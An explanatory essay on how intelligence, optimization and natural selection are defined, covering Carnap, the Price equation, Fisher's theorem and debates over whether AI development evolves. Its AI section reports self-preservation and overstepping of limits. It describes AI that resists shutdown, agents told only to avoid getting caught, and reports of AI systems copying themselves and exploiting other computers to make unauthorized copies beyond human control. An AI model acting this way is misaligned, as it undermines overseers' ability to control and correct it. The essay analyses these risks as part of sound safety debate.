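# Defining intelligence, optimization and evolution

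## What the three words mean, and what a definition can do

Writers on biology and artificial intelligence (AI) often use the concepts of intelligence, optimization and evolution together. In loose everyday use, intelligence is the ability to think and learn well, optimization is making something as good as it can be, and evolution is the gradual change of living things. Each word also has several technical meanings, so two people may use the same word to mean different things. The differences matter to biologists because they often describe organisms as if someone had designed them well, and to AI researchers because they need to know what they are trying to build and how to tell whether they have built it. Researchers seeking a theory of agents (things that act toward goals) want terms that apply equally to a bacterium, a person, a company and a computer program.

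Anyone who says "evolution optimized humans to be intelligent" makes at least five claims. The first is that the inherited traits of human ancestors changed over many generations, which hardly any biologist disputes. The second is that more intelligent ancestors left more descendants because of their intelligence, and not by luck. "Optimized" adds a third, that the process pushed some quantity up, perhaps toward its highest possible value. "To be intelligent" suggests a fourth, that intelligence was that quantity, though it might have been only a means to leaving offspring or a side effect of some other change. The fifth is that humans are intelligent in a sense that one could also look for in other animals or in machines. A listener can accept the first two claims and reject the rest. Some listeners will also infer that evolution worked like an engineer and must therefore be somewhat intelligent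 itself, but the sentence doesn't imply this.

### Scores, offspring and bits

An objective function is a rule that ranks options by giving each one a score. Suppose a baker can choose among eight oven temperatures and eight baking times. The 64 combinations are the search space, the set of options under consideration, and the average mark from a panel of tasters can serve as the objective function. In the plainest sense, the baker optimizes by looking for a combination with a high mark. If the baker changes the rule, say by subtracting the cost of fuel, a different combination may score highest even though the search space is the same. If the best loaf needs a temperature outside the eight, the baker can't find it by changing the scoring rule.

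Bits measure how far someone has narrowed the possibilities, and each bit is one halving. Getting from 64 combinations to a single one takes six halvings (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), or six bits. A baker who would accept any of the best eight needs only three. In general, narrowing N equally likely possibilities to n of them takes log₂(N/n) bits. This need not be a whole number, and going from 64 to 10 takes about 2.7 bits. When some possibilities are likelier than others, each bit halves the total probability of the remaining possibilities instead of their number.

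A utility function is an objective function that assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, in the standard theory, the agent compares options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a traveller assigns 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving at all. A slow train that will certainly arrive late has a utility of 6. A fast train with an even chance of arriving on time or breaking down for good averages 5, so the traveller takes the slow one. Squaring the numbers keeps the outcomes in the same order (100, 36, 0), but the fast train now averages 50 against the slow train's 36, so the traveller takes the fast one. Any numbers in the right order are enough to rank options whose results are known, but under uncertainty the gaps between the numbers also matter.

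Evolution, in the biological sense, is change in inherited traits over generations. One cause is natural selection, which happens when heritable variants leave different numbers of offspring. The fitness of an organism or a variant is its expected number of offspring, and its relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. Suppose 50 green and 50 brown beetles copy themselves and then die, leaving an average of one offspring per green beetle and three per brown. The population average is two, so the relative fitness of green is 0.5 and that of brown is 1.5. The next generation has 50 green and 150 brown beetles, so brown has gone from half the population to three quarters. If the beetles' colour came from their food rather than their parents, brown beetles could still have more offspring, but that would not change the proportions of the colours.

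The word "expected" matters too. If a falling branch kills a brown beetle before it breeds, that beetle has no offspring, but the fitness of brown is still three. In a small population, a run of such accidents can change the proportions without natural selection.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured its earlier versions for what they did. If brown colouring spread among beetles because it hid them from birds, it is an adaptation for hiding. If it spread because the same gene also thickens the shell, the thick shell is the adaptation and the colour is a by-product. Fitness assigns a number to each variant, much as an objective function does to each option, which is one reason people describe evolution as optimization.

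### Reporting, stipulating, explicating

People who define a word may have different aims. Some want to report how people already use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls these definitions descriptive, and a poor fit with existing usage counts against them. A descriptive definition can fit the actual cases, every possible case, or the meaning of the word as well. "The first President of the United States" picks out George Washington, but another man might have won the office. On a widely held view, "H₂O" picks out water in every possible case, but it is not what a child means by "water". Definitions of intelligence usually have to fit possible cases, because people want them to cover machines that nobody has built yet.

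An author who stipulates a definition gives a word a meaning that need not match its earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Because rationality is part of the definition, nobody can object that some raimexes are irrational, and nobody learns anything about the world from hearing that they are rational.

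Explication lies in between, since an author keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced the term in 1945 and explained the method most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The author first shows informally, with examples, which use of the word is meant. Alfred Tarski's account of truth, for instance, covers "true" as in "true sentence" but not as in "true friend".

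Carnap set four requirements for the new concept, all of them matters of degree, which Brun (2015) examines in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter, though considerable differences are acceptable. It must also be more exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many laws or generalizations. Finally, it should be simple, though Carnap used simplicity mainly to choose between candidates that met the other requirements about equally well.

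Carnap's stock example is the concept zoologists adopted in place of the everyday concept of a fish. He called it "piscis", and it means roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. It excludes whales, which were once clear cases of fish. The new concept gave zoologists the ability to generalize. Brun points out that piscis would be the better concept for zoology even if it were exactly as vague as fish.

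A better example of an exact definition departing from usage is the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* discusses. Astronomers had been finding bodies in orbit around the Sun that resembled the nine known planets, and they had no binding rule for what to call them. Under the Union's rule, a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight of the nine meet all three conditions, but Pluto fails the last. The Union could have kept Pluto by dropping that condition, but the definition would then have included Ceres, a round body in the asteroid belt that was not usually called a planet. A list of the nine names would have been exact and faithful to usage, but it would not have helped astronomers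 classify new discoveries.

One everyday word may need more than one explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap distinguished two things scientists may mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. They may mean that the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E, written P(H | E), is above some threshold. Or they may mean that E makes H more probable than it was before, so that P(H | E) > P(H).

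Mixing the two leads to absurd results. Suppose the probability that it rained last night is 0.5, and the probability that the mayor is left-handed is 0.1, with no connection between them. Learning that it rained doubles the probability of the joint claim "it rained and the mayor is left-handed" from 0.05 to 0.1, so the rain confirms the joint claim in the sense of raising its probability. By the plausible rule that whatever confirms a joint claim confirms each of its parts, the rain also confirms that the mayor is left-handed, even though the probability of that stays at 0.1. But the rule is safe only for confirmation in the threshold sense, and a probability of 0.1 puts the joint claim below any reasonable threshold. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, had observed in 1945 that assumptions about confirmation that look like truisms can together imply that every statement confirms every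 other. Carnap's distinction blocks the argument because some of the assumptions hold for one sense and some for the other.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it is no loss if they disappear when someone states them more clearly. Brun thinks the answer depends on the purpose. The botanist's "berry" excludes strawberries and blackberries and includes bananas and aubergines, which makes it a poor concept for a cook but does no harm in botany. Brun allows that Strawson has a point when the everyday concept is itself being studied. That is the case for someone who wants to know what people mean when they call a dog intelligent, but probably not for an engineer who wants a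 target to build toward.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applies Carnap's list to AI in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a good working definition is similar to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible. A working definition sets out how its author wants to use a concept, whereas a dictionary definition sums up current use. Wang remarks that the dictionary definition of AI is easy, since it is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that definition to judge whether a paper is in scope, but it doesn't help a team decide what to build.

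The criteria already rule out some definitions of intelligence. To be similar to existing usage, a definition must count an average human as intelligent and leave open whether animals, machines and extraterrestrials can be. It must also not cover everything, since most people would not call a program that sorts a list intelligent. Wang wants a sharp boundary too, so he rejects definitions that use "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining them first. He prefers formal definitions but does not think formality is enough, because people still argue about how to apply the axioms of probability even though the axioms are completely precise.

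Wang differs a little from Carnap on fruitfulness. Carnap looked for laws, while Wang asks whether a definition gives researchers a clear goal and helps them decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce. He also admits that the criteria conflict, since a simpler definition may be less fruitful. The final choice is something like a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights, so people who accept all four criteria can still disagree considerably. Wang mentions a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis that identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. He defines intelligence as adaptation, in his broad sense of the word, with insufficient knowledge and resources.

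### Words with no common core

An explication is supposed to preserve the central uses of a word, but some words may have no single centre. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) using the word "game". He asked readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and so on, and see whether anything is common to all of them. He thought they would find only overlapping and criss-crossing similarities, like those in build, eye colour and gait among members of a family, and he called these "family resemblances". Philosophers now commonly speak of "family resemblance concepts", though Sandis, who notes this in *Family Games*, finds the phrase problematic.

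Four games show how things can share a name without all sharing a feature. The relevant features are competition, skill, luck and amusement. Poker played for a living has the first three but may be no fun. Solitaire has skill, luck and amusement but no opponent. Snakes and ladders has everything except skill, and a friendly game of chess has everything except luck. Any two of these games share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. One could still define a game as anything with at least three of the features, and for some purposes that might be a good explication. But it would fail as a report of how people use the word, because it would not fit odd cases such as a child throwing a ball against a wall.

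Wittgenstein made the same claim about numbers and about language, whose phenomena he said have "no one thing in common" (quoted in McGinn, *Against Family Resemblance*). Whether "intelligence" is such a word is debatable. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, takes the possibility seriously. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), he objects that Wang has defined intelligence but not AI, and he proposes to define AI as computational cognition. He uses "cognition" to cover a long list of things, including belief, emotion, language, learning, memory, perception and planning, that he says are related by family resemblance.

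Wang would reject "cognition" as another vague word that needs defining. Rapaport replies that making each item on the list precise is part of the work of AI and the other cognitive sciences, so it would happen during the research and need not come first. He thinks one-sentence definitions are good enough for dictionaries and quick overviews, but anyone who really wants to understand a subject needs at least an encyclopedia article, a textbook or a research program.

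## When does something evolve by natural selection?

Evolution has more exact definitions than intelligence, but some are broader than others. Population geneticists often define it as any change in gene frequencies, which are the proportions of the different versions of a gene in a population. Suppose 80 finches live on an island and each has two copies of a gene that affects beak length. Of the 160 copies, 40 (25%) are the long-beaked version. A storm then blows in 20 finches that carry only that version, so it now makes up 80 of 200 copies (40%). If all the birds breed equally well, the next generation will also have about 40%. By the geneticists' definition, the population has evolved, even though long beaks gave no bird an advantage.

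Defining evolution as a change in gene frequencies covers migration, mutation and chance as well as natural selection, which suits a geneticist who has to account for all of them. But songs that young birds learn from older ones can change over generations while gene frequencies stay the same, and companies and computer programs have no genes. To ask whether those things evolve, we need a definition that doesn't mention genes.

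### From three conditions to a matter of degree

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote them in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a paper about natural selection and AI. First, individuals in a population must differ in their bodies or behaviour. Second, the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness is heritable. In 1985, Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity. Each is necessary, and the three together are sufficient. The green and brown beetles that inherit their colour meet all three, while beetles that get their colour from their food don't meet the heredity condition.

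Lewontin's conditions require that some types reproduce more than others, but the reason doesn't matter. A beetle's brown colour can meet them even if it is only a by-product of a gene that thickens the shell, and only the thick shell helps the beetle reproduce. In 2007 Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, required that the trait itself help cause the extra offspring. Under his version, only the thick shell evolves by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety adopts this version in an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), but he counts the information an individual leaves behind instead of its offspring.

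Hendrycks makes the change because ideas can pass from one generation to the next by imitation, without anything that looks like reproduction. He requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further and uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. On this account, interactions with the environment need only affect fitness and so change the mix of variants over time. This might help explain the origin of life, when nothing could reproduce yet. But this account also seems to include any collection whose sturdier members outlast the others, such as pebbles on a beach.

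Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree instead of drawing a single boundary. As Boudry and Friederich describe it, he places populations in a space with several dimensions, where some are "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution and others are "marginal". One dimension is the fidelity of copying. DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 bases, and proofreading and repair reduce that at least a hundredfold, so lineages keep most of what works but still produce new variants. Another is how far reproduction is limited to specialized cells, as it is in animals. It also matters whether small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness, because this lets a population improve gradually. Success should also depend more on an individual's own characteristics than on its location.

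Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear line between reproductive and other cells, or between one generation and the next. Cells in a growing body copy themselves accurately, but differences in fitness don't determine which survive. Empires and societies expand or shrink because of their characteristics, but it is hard to say when one has been born. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation. On Godfrey-Smith's view, two people can agree on every fact about empires and still disagree about whether they evolve by natural selection, because one means the minimum requirements and the other means the paradigm case.

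### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in an average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's trait, such as its height, and w is the number of offspring it has. A bar and E both mean an average over the parents. Δz is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait, while Δz̄ is the change in the population average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The first term therefore measures the effect of some parents having more offspring than others, and the second measures the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

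Suppose four parents with traits 1, 1, 3 and 3 have 1, 1, 2 and 2 offspring, respectively. The average trait is 2 and the average number of offspring is 1.5. The products of trait and offspring are 1, 1, 6 and 6, which average 3.5, so the covariance is 3.5 − (1.5 × 2) = 0.5. If every child has exactly its parent's trait, the second term is zero and the average trait rises by 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. This matches the traits of the six children, which are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3 and average 2.33.

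Now suppose the children of the 3s are 2s, perhaps because food has become scarce. The first term is still +0.33. But Δz is −1 for the two larger parents, so wΔz is 0, 0, −2 and −2, which averages −1. Dividing by 1.5 makes the second term −0.67. The average falls to 1.67, even though natural selection favoured larger values of the trait. If the children of the 3s had been 2.5s, the two terms would have cancelled and the average would have stayed at 2. So natural selection can be acting on a trait even when its average doesn't change.

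The first term depends only on relative numbers of offspring. If all four parents had twice as many children, the covariance would double to 1, but the average number of offspring would also double, so the trait would still rise by 0.33. A gene that saves a whole species from extinction doesn't become more common as a result, because it helps members without the gene just as much.

### Corporations and nanodevices

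Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used the covariance part of the equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) to answer Perry Metzger. Metzger had argued that natural selection would continue indefinitely because it needs only limited resources and several competitors that can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of reasoning because it left out how much natural selection there would be.

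In biology, even a single useful mutation takes a long time to spread through a population. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage starts in one individual and usually dies out by chance. Its chance of fixation, which means spreading to the whole population, is about twice the advantage, or 6%. On average, the mutation would have to arise about 17 times before one copy took over. For a population N of 100,000 and an advantage s of 0.03, a successful copy takes about 768 generations to spread, by the standard approximation 2 ln(N)/s. A complex adaptation needs many such genes, and some of them are useful only once others have spread.

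DNA lasts long enough for this because copying introduces only about 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation. At that rate, a 1,000-base gene has less than a 1% chance of picking up any error over 768 generations along one line of descent.

Corporations compete, sometimes produce spin-offs and sometimes fail, but they copy themselves badly. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If each spin-off keeps half of what set its parent apart, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so any advantage is mostly lost long before it could combine with another. Yudkowsky adds that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would have had at most about ten generations so far.

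He accepts that incompetent companies go bust, so the ones we see are likely to be more competent than average. Similarly, we are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time. But a long-lived star doesn't pass its longevity on to new stars, so nobody expects stars to contain intricate machinery that makes them last. If one new company in eight survives, bankruptcy narrows the possibilities by three bits. A complicated feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply nearly all of them by designing it.

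Self-replicating nanodevices, molecular machines that nobody has built, are a harder case because they could copy digital instructions accurately for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky cites a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit scrambles all of them on decryption. Almost no mutant would then work. An assembly error might still pass from one device to the next outside the instructions, as a misfolded protein does in prion diseases. In Yudkowsky's example, such an error cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of about one part in a hundred million. By the approximation above, it would take billions of generations to spread, and the devices would run out of atoms first. Starting from one device, 266 doublings would produce about 10⁸⁰ of them, roughly the number of atoms in the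 observable universe. After the atoms ran out, there would be few new generations unless old devices kept dying and freeing up material.

Yudkowsky ends with a list of properties that together are enough to produce complex adaptations:

- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the two
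- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births of a large fraction of the breeding population
- all of this continuing through many iterations

The list keeps Lewontin's conditions but requires large amounts and long durations. It doesn't show that every item is necessary or that corporations don't evolve at all. A population of companies that copy themselves badly can still meet Lewontin's minimum for a few generations. The essay's title therefore claims more than its argument supports. The argument supports only the narrower claim that natural selection among whole companies is far too weak to have produced their complicated features.

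### Objections to the argument

The Price equation can't rule anything out by itself, because it is true of every population. The average among the offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, and subtracting the parents' average z̄ and rearranging gives the equation. This derivation assumes no biology, so the equation also holds for corporations. It would hold even if rolling dice determined the numbers of offspring, since w is the number an individual actually has, not its fitness. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on his claims about how companies and nanodevices copy themselves.

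The equation doesn't predict the future either. In the example with perfect inheritance, the average rises by 0.33 in the first generation but only 0.27 in the next, even if the 3s keep having twice as many offspring, because they already make up two thirds of the population. *From episodes to populations* discusses a model in which persistence plays the role of fitness, and calls the model's correspondence with the Price equation "diagnostic rather than generative", since the covariance has to be recalculated each generation and doesn't produce the change. Hendrycks says the equation formally justifies the three conditions. It may, but we can't use it to predict which traits will spread among AI systems.

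A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more practical problem. If nanobots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, a mutant whose circuit doesn't work will keep copying itself. If it doubles every 1,000 seconds, it will have more than a billion descendants after 30 doublings, in a little over eight hours. This takes one mutation and no complex adaptation, and the mutant doesn't face the long odds of a gene with a 3% advantage, because its competitors have stopped reproducing. Encrypting the instructions would help only if they included the stopping circuit and no assembly error could disable it. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to expect nanodevices to develop elaborate new organs, but it doesn't show that the devices are safe.

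The argument about companies also depends on the assumption that the company is what has to reproduce. Another commenter pointed out that companies can copy a successful idea without reproducing biologically. A third replied that this happens less than one might think, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of effort to spread it. Still, practices do spread between firms and can outlive the firms that invented them.

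Boudry and Friederich cite Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, leading researchers of cultural evolution, on "oblique" transmission, in which individuals inherit features from members of an older generation who aren't their parents. Features can also pass between members of the same generation, which is called horizontal transmission. Hendrycks describes something similar in web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users as Chrome improved, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

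Copying from many sources can also make up for copying badly. If an apprentice potter copies one pot with a typical error of 10%, mistakes build up quickly over generations. An apprentice who averages 25 pots with independent errors ends up with an error of about 2%. However, averaging also blends away unusual variants, including good ones. Yudkowsky's argument from poor heredity therefore holds for companies as units, but it doesn't necessarily hold for the techniques, habits and ideas inside them. That depends on how accurately each of those spreads, which would have to be measured. His other point, that people often design new practices deliberately, is harder to answer. In those cases, natural selection among practices explains only part of the result.

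Finally, a loose analogy can be useful. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the deliberate breeding of animals and plants, then moved to cases where people favoured certain animals without planning to change the breed, and then to nature, where there is no breeder. The analogy worked because all three cases involve heritable variation and unequal reproduction, but it would have misled readers who concluded that nature has a breeder's foresight. Similarly, thinking of markets as evolving may help an investor remember that successful companies are a biased sample. But expecting companies to have adaptations as intricate as an eye, without anyone having designed them, would require the further conditions on Yudkowsky's list.

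### Breeding AI or letting it loose

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI and concludes that natural selection may become a dominant force in its development. He expects there to be many AI agents with different goals and abilities. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify old models or reuse their designs, data and training environments. Some agents will spread more widely because they are cheaper, more accurate or only look useful. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential agents will probably be selfish. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling them not to get caught. Agents told only not to get caught have more options, so they will tend to outcompete the others.

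Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they say Hendrycks needs a narrower meaning of natural selection to reach his conclusion. They attribute the tendency toward selfishness to blind natural selection, in which nobody chooses who breeds. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and say it "goes feral" when it escapes that control. By this definition AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They don't think domesticated means safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing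 without human control would be very dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions don't settle which traits will spread. But Hendrycks had considered breeding, and he argues in his appendix that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices work much like natural selection. Part of the dispute is therefore a factual one about what customers, companies and regulators reward. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which became safer while competing with one another because passengers and regulators cared about safety. Hendrycks thinks competition has been making AI less safe.

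The word "selfish" also shifts in meaning. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at others' expense and whether or not the system intends it. By that standard a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish too, since its floppy ears lead people to breed more of them. In this sense, it is easy to predict that AI will be selfish, but selfish AI is not necessarily a threat. An AI that resists shutdown because it wants to survive is much more worrying, but Lewontin's conditions alone don't make such an AI likely.

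Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry revived the argument in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which natural selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry says this is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral animals, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find it much less reassuring. People have bred animals mostly for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Breeders of AI will want more cognitive ability, and that could narrow the gap in ability that lets humans keep control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a board, so it is weak evidence about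 agents that can write code and use other computers.

They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors think it is becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry answers that humans chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared in Tierra, followed by parasites of the parasites. When many users modify freely available models, Müller and his co-authors think the process is more like ecology than husbandry, while Boudry sees the users as breeders with different tastes, like those of medieval crops.

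*Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich had themselves given the example of breeders who selected potatoes by their visible traits and sometimes ended up with poisonous ones. The reply also cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. It concedes that this isn't yet a result of evolution. Copying is a form of reproduction, but evolution by natural selection also needs heritable differences that affect how many copies survive. Such copying does, however, weaken the reassurance that people control reproduction, the part of the definition that Boudry relies on most.

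In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh propose a practical test that checks an AI deployment for five properties: autonomous replication, lasting inheritance of things such as memories or code, ways of producing variation, pressures that favour some variants, and access to the outside world. They count benchmarks among the pressures, so both a breeding program and an ecosystem can meet that condition. The test distinguishes the two mainly by whether agents can replicate autonomously and reach the outside world. According to Boudry, the Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and pressure from benchmarks, but its agents don't reproduce on their own outside the laboratory.

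## Does natural selection maximize anything, and do its products pursue it?

People often say that natural selection optimizes organisms for fitness. They may mean that it raises the average fitness of a population, that it produces organisms that look designed to have as many offspring as possible, or that those organisms actually try to. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Biologists disagree about the first two, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Behavioural ecologists often assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that the assumption can be justified.

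### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's mean fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The additive genetic part is what one can predict by adding up a separate contribution from each copy of each gene. Variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can never fall.

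When generations don't overlap, the predicted rise is the additive variance divided by the mean. In the evenly split population of green and brown beetles, the mean fitness is 2 and every beetle's fitness (1 or 3) is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1 and the predicted rise is 0.5. The next generation is three quarters brown, and its mean fitness is 2.5, as predicted.

The prediction works because each colour keeps the same fitness as the proportions change. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) borrows a textbook example in which fitness does change. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trees spread, but trunks take resources to grow, and once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

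Suppose these plants copy themselves too. A bush leaves 3 offspring when there are no trees, a tree always leaves one more than a bush would, and shade reduces each plant's offspring by 2 times the fraction of trees. When half the plants are trees, bushes leave 2 offspring and trees leave 3. The mean is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.1. Trees increase to 60% of the population, but the extra shade means that bushes now leave 1.8 offspring and trees 2.8, for a mean of 2.4. Mean fitness has fallen by 0.1, and it will keep falling until every plant is a tree with 2 offspring.

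The theorem is still true because it covers only part of the change, a reading George Price proposed in 1972. To calculate that part, one takes the average effect of each gene version on fitness in the first generation, holds those effects fixed, and works out how far the new gene frequencies alone would move the mean. If trees and bushes still left 3 and 2 offspring, the mean would rise to 2.6, exactly as predicted. The theorem leaves out the 0.2 drop caused by the extra shade.

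Price first described the part of the change that the theorem covers as due to natural selection, but he expressed doubts later in the same paper. Birch shares those doubts, because natural selection made the trees more common and so also caused the extra shade. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested that the theorem describes natural selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that natural selection often can't act without changing that environment. Okasha's version then means only that mean fitness rises when the kinds of change that lower it are absent.

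Mean fitness rises reliably in a simple model with one gene, random mating, and survival rates that don't depend on how common each variant is. With two genes that interact, mean fitness can fall even if those rates are constant, as Patrick Moran showed in 1964. This is because offspring get new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

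### A harmful gene that spreads

Mean fitness can fall much further when inheritance is biased. A parent with two different versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its eggs or sperm. Suppose one version, D, instead gets into 90% of the parent's eggs or sperm, and that offspring with two copies of D die before breeding while all others survive.

Let q be the frequency of D among the eggs and sperm that form a new generation. If they combine at random, a fraction q² of the offspring have two copies and die, while 2q(1 − q) have one copy. The one-copy carriers make up 2q(1 − q)/(1 − q²) of the survivors, which simplifies to 2q/(1 + q). Since 90% of their eggs and sperm contain D, its frequency in the next generation is

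q' = 1.8q/(1 + q)

D spreads as long as 1 + q is less than 1.8, so its frequency, q, settles at 0.8. Starting from 1%, it reaches about 65% after ten generations and 79% after fifteen. Mean survival is 1 − q², so it falls from almost 1 to 0.57 after ten generations, 0.37 after fifteen, and finally 0.36. If each surviving adult accounts for 2.5 newborns, the population eventually shrinks by 10% every generation.

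Whether natural selection did the damage depends on what we count. If we count the offspring of organisms, the Price equation supports the view that biased inheritance did the damage and natural selection opposed it. At the resting point, deaths cut the frequency of D from 0.8 to 0.44 among the survivors, and the bias brings it back to 0.8. But if we count copies of genes, D spreads because it leaves more copies than its rival, which is natural selection at the level of genes. The trees are a clearer counterexample because their inheritance is unbiased and natural selection alone lowers their mean fitness.

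### Organisms that look designed

Ecologists usually mean something different, that each organism behaves as if it had chosen the best available option for its own fitness, given what the others are doing. The forest fits this description. When every plant is a tree, each leaves 2 offspring, and one that stayed a bush would leave only 1. All of them would do better as bushes, but no plant could do better by changing alone, so the forest is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

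Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to prove that natural selection leads to this kind of individual maximization. His project, called formal Darwinism, connects the Price equation to optimization problems like those used in economics, which have a set of options and an objective function. Here the options are the traits an organism could have, and the objective function is its expected relative fitness. When organisms affect their relatives, Grafen uses inclusive fitness, which also counts the extra offspring an individual helps its relatives to have, weighted by how closely they are related. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its sister can raise three more, it loses 1 and gains 3 × ½, so its inclusive fitness rises by ½.

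Grafen proved four links between the two sides:

- If every individual has the best available trait, natural selection has nothing to change, and no alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If all of them fall short by the same amount, natural selection has nothing to change yet, but a better alternative would spread.
- If they differ in their scores, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with the score.
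- If natural selection has nothing to change and no alternative would spread, every individual has the best available trait.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair (which excludes D), and that all individuals face the same problem. They also assume that fitness doesn't depend on how common each trait is. Later work suggests treating the make-up of the population as part of the environment, but then the best trait can change from one generation to the next.

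Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show where populations end up. His main example is the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause a severe disease. Suppose the survival rate is 80% with no copies, 100% with one and 20% with two. The gene then settles at a frequency of 20%, so 64% of newborns have no copies, 32% have one and 4% have two. The population is stable, and its mean survival of 84% is the highest that any frequency of the gene allows. Yet only about a third of people have the best trait, so most do worse than they might. In the forest, by contrast, every individual did as well as it could, but the mean was low.

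Conversely, if everyone has exactly one copy of the gene, the whole population has the best trait and, according to Grafen's links, natural selection has nothing to change. Yet after one generation of random mating, a quarter have no copies, a quarter have two, and mean survival drops from 100% to 75%. Okasha and Cédric Paternotte pointed out that Grafen's test for whether natural selection has anything to change includes hypothetical genes, so the answer is yes whenever individuals differ in fitness, even if no actual gene is changing in frequency. Grafen himself raised cases like the sickle-cell gene and has conceded that they may call the meaning of the links into question.

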